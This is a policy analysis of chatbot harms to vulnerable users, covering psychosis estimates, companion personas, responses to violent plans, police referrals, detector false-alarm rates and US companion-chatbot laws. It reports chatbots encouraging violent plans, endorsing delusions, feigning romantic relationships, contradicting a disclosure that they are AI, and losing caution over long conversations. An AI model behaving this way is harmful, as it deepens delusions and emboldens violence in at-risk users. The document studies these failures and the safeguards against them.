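In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

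OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate of the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania. Its weekly users had grown to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the earlier rate, about 630,000 of them would have shown such signs each week, up from an estimated 560,000. But the rate may have changed, since OpenAI has altered its models and expected its measurement methods to change too.

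These figures come from OpenAI's own classifiers, and nobody outside the company has verified them, as Diel and colleagues point out. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. If the classifiers wrongly flagged just 0.03 per cent of 800 million users, that would be 240,000 people, or more than two fifths of the 560,000. They could also miss people who hide their symptoms or never mention them.

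### Staying in a romantic persona

Sarai told Chail that it was an AI, then told him the next day that their love was real. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are programs would not have changed the first answer. The chat log supports a stricter design, in which the chatbot drops its persona when a user seriously asks whether it is real and does not contradict that answer later. The developer could store a short note of the exchange to keep later replies consistent with it.

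No published test seems to measure exactly this. The nearest evidence concerns emotional reliance, which OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to discourage. In the company's sample conversation, a user says he prefers talking to AIs, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give him, not replace them. The answer is good, but it ends by asking why talking to ChatGPT is easier than talking to people, which invites him to continue.

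Moore and colleagues also measured how often models behaved as if they had a relationship with the user, for example by expressing romantic affection. Rates ranged from 7 per cent of replies for GPT-5.4-mini to 53 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 27 per cent of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers can evidently build models that do this far less often. The test did not cover companion apps, whose makers have less reason to reduce this behaviour because many of their customers want affection.

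### Approving a violent plan

Sarai approved of Chail's plan, and ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Van Rootselaar's. Hilliard did not find that Sarai's approval contributed to Chail's offences, but he accepted that Sarai led Chail to give up by telling him that his purpose was to live. So the only judicial finding that a chatbot's reply changed a defendant's behaviour is about a reply that dissuaded him. The finding comes from a single case and depends on Chail's own account, but it is a reason to design chatbots that argue against violence as well as refuse to help with it.

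A model can be good at avoiding harmful replies but poor at discouraging harm. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1 per cent of the relevant replies and discouraged it in 63 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed or displayed delusions in only about 13 per cent of its replies, among the best results. But it discouraged harm in just 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the chatbots in the original conversations. A company that tested only for bad replies could easily have thought Qwen3.5-9B was safe.

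OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, but to discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and give users thought to be under 18 less practical information about weapons (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). It will also be able to end a chat in which a user keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

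OpenAI has not yet published measurements of how well these limits work. The first limit matches an allegation in Florida's lawsuit that ChatGPT provided information about previous mass shootings (Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026)). Ending chats may stop some persistent users but may also send the most determined to a product with weaker safeguards. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar wrote about switching to another company's AI when ChatGPT became more cautious.

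### Why an abrupt refusal can do harm

A refusal that is appropriate when someone asks for help with a crime may be bad for someone who is frightened and deluded. A man who believes people are plotting against him may conclude from a sudden refusal that the chatbot has joined them. If he has already withdrawn from friends and family, he may also lose the last place where he talks about his fears. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's case, the doctors agreed limits on chatbot use with the patient instead of simply taking the chatbot away.

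Psychiatrists generally avoid agreeing with a delusion or arguing about it. They take the person's distress seriously, say that they see things differently, ask about sleep and safety, and try to involve someone the person trusts. They become more direct when somebody is in danger. This approach comes from experience with patients, and researchers have not established how well it works for a chatbot. Mehta and colleagues modelled the effect of chatbots' endorsements on users' delusions, and say refusals and corrections still need study.

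OpenAI's sample reply follows much of this approach. The imaginary user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges that he is scared, tells him that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line.

Parts of the reply are less convincing. It tells him that he is not "crazy" and that he is "paying very close attention", which a suspicious man could take as praise for his vigilance. ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg similar reassurance. The reply also ends with "Let's keep talking", although someone who has been up all night with a chatbot would do better to stop and sleep. A safer reply would help him contact a person and then end the conversation.

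### Losing caution over a long conversation

The court record contains little evidence of this failure. Chail used Replika for only 23 days, and on Christmas Eve his chatbot, Sarai, was still objecting to the prospect of his death. None of ChatGPT's replies to Whittemore are public. Support for a design change comes mainly from tests.

Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the real conversation that came before each test. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of relationship behaviour by about 6, and made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. These estimates control for how often the chatbot had behaved that way earlier in the conversation. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41 per cent of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30 per cent.

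OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and it moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model, but it has not published separate results for either measure. It has reported more about "safety summaries", which it introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). When a conversation contains signs of a serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note. ChatGPT can consult the note in later conversations, for a limited time and only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

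Ikner's alleged questions show why safety summaries could help. A question about when a student union is busiest is more worrying from a user who has also been asking about suicide and weapons. Safety summaries can carry a warning from one conversation to the next, just as memory can carry over a user's delusion.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, its updates increased safe replies by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm but by only 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the increases were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. The company did not give the starting rates, so a 16 per cent increase could mean a rise from 50 to 58 per cent or from 80 to 93.

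The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone for weeks. For example, if a summary recorded a novelist's murder scene as a threat, ChatGPT might become more cautious in its replies without the novelist knowing why.

### When a company should alert the police

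When OpenAI's software flags a conversation, reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. The company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Under its policy on government requests, it also discloses user data if the authorities have valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

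OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reporting users since it decided not to report Van Rootselaar. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, explained the change in a letter to the Canadian government two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. O'Leary (2026) wrote that under the new rules the company would report Van Rootselaar's account, which it had banned in June 2025. This makes it harder to argue that the new threshold would have been unworkable, though it does not prove that the old decision was negligent.

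The main argument for reporting is that the police may not otherwise learn of a threat, as was probably true of Zhou's. Officers can also check things that a reviewer reading a chat cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun or has been following someone. Zhou's case supports reporting specific threats against a named person, but it is a much weaker guide to handling users who write about violence in general.

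OpenAI has disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular statistics. The most useful would be how many referrals the police found justified and how many attackers the company failed to report.

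OpenAI cited the earlier arrest of a farmer in Brazil as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plans. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI about him, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities, who held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The sheriff's office in Florida had the same problem with Zhou's log. A company that reports a user should preserve the whole conversation and include the relevant replies in its report, because they may show that the user was writing a story or that the chatbot had prompted him.

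Reporting users to the police can put them at risk, as well as discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone who is psychotic, especially if he already believes the authorities are after him. Companies may also report doubtful cases. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), Anthropic gave police identifying information about users who had made threats in five conversations, even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible. Those threats were against the company's staff and offices, so its decisions may not show how it treats threats against other people.

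A company could instead contact someone the user trusts. OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults nominate a contact. Alerting a contact could bring help sooner and with less risk than a police visit. It would work badly if the user's delusion was about the person he nominated, and Soelberg's delusion was about his mother.

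### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on how rare attackers are as well as on how accurate the software is. In an invented example, a chatbot has one billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. The software detects 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Staff then review every flagged user, recognise 80 per cent of the real attackers and wrongly pass on 1 per cent of the other flagged users.

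| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning an attack | Share who are planning one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 72 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 140 |

The software correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless users but still produces about a million false alarms. If the flags arrived over a year and each took ten minutes to review, the company would need about a hundred full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. But if the company reported everyone the reviewers referred, the police would receive about 140 names for each real attacker. The reviewers would also have missed 18 of the 90 attackers the software had flagged.

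The result depends on what the company is looking for. Mass attacks are extremely rare, but serious threats against a partner or relative are more common. If 10,000 of the billion users were planning serious violence of any kind, about one in 112 of the people flagged by the software would be a real case before human review. Reviewers may also do better or worse than in the example. Some of the harmless messages that the software flags look alarming to a person too, so human review may remove fewer false alarms than the company hopes.

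A company can accept many false alarms if the response is mild, such as making the chatbot more careful, because mistaken flags will annoy some writers and historians but do little other harm. A police referral needs much stronger evidence, preferably including a specific threat or something the user has done. OpenAI's system of automatic flags followed by human review is sensible for this reason, but outsiders can't tell how well it works without error rates.

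### What New York and California require

Two American laws now regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, applies to systems that simulate a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The operator must tell users they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. It must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

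California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

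Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion under California's definition is debatable. It is a general-purpose product, but the definition depends partly on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, and many people use ChatGPT for that. Diel and colleagues note that several other states have restricted the use of AI for mental health. Illinois, for example, has banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional.

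The New York and California laws mainly address suicide and users who mistake a chatbot for a person. Neither requires a company to detect delusions, challenge a violent plan or report a threat to the police. Their suicide provisions might have helped Chail, who wrote repeatedly about his own death, if Replika had recognised what he meant. The required reminders that a chatbot is not human would probably have helped less, since Sarai had already told him it was an AI.
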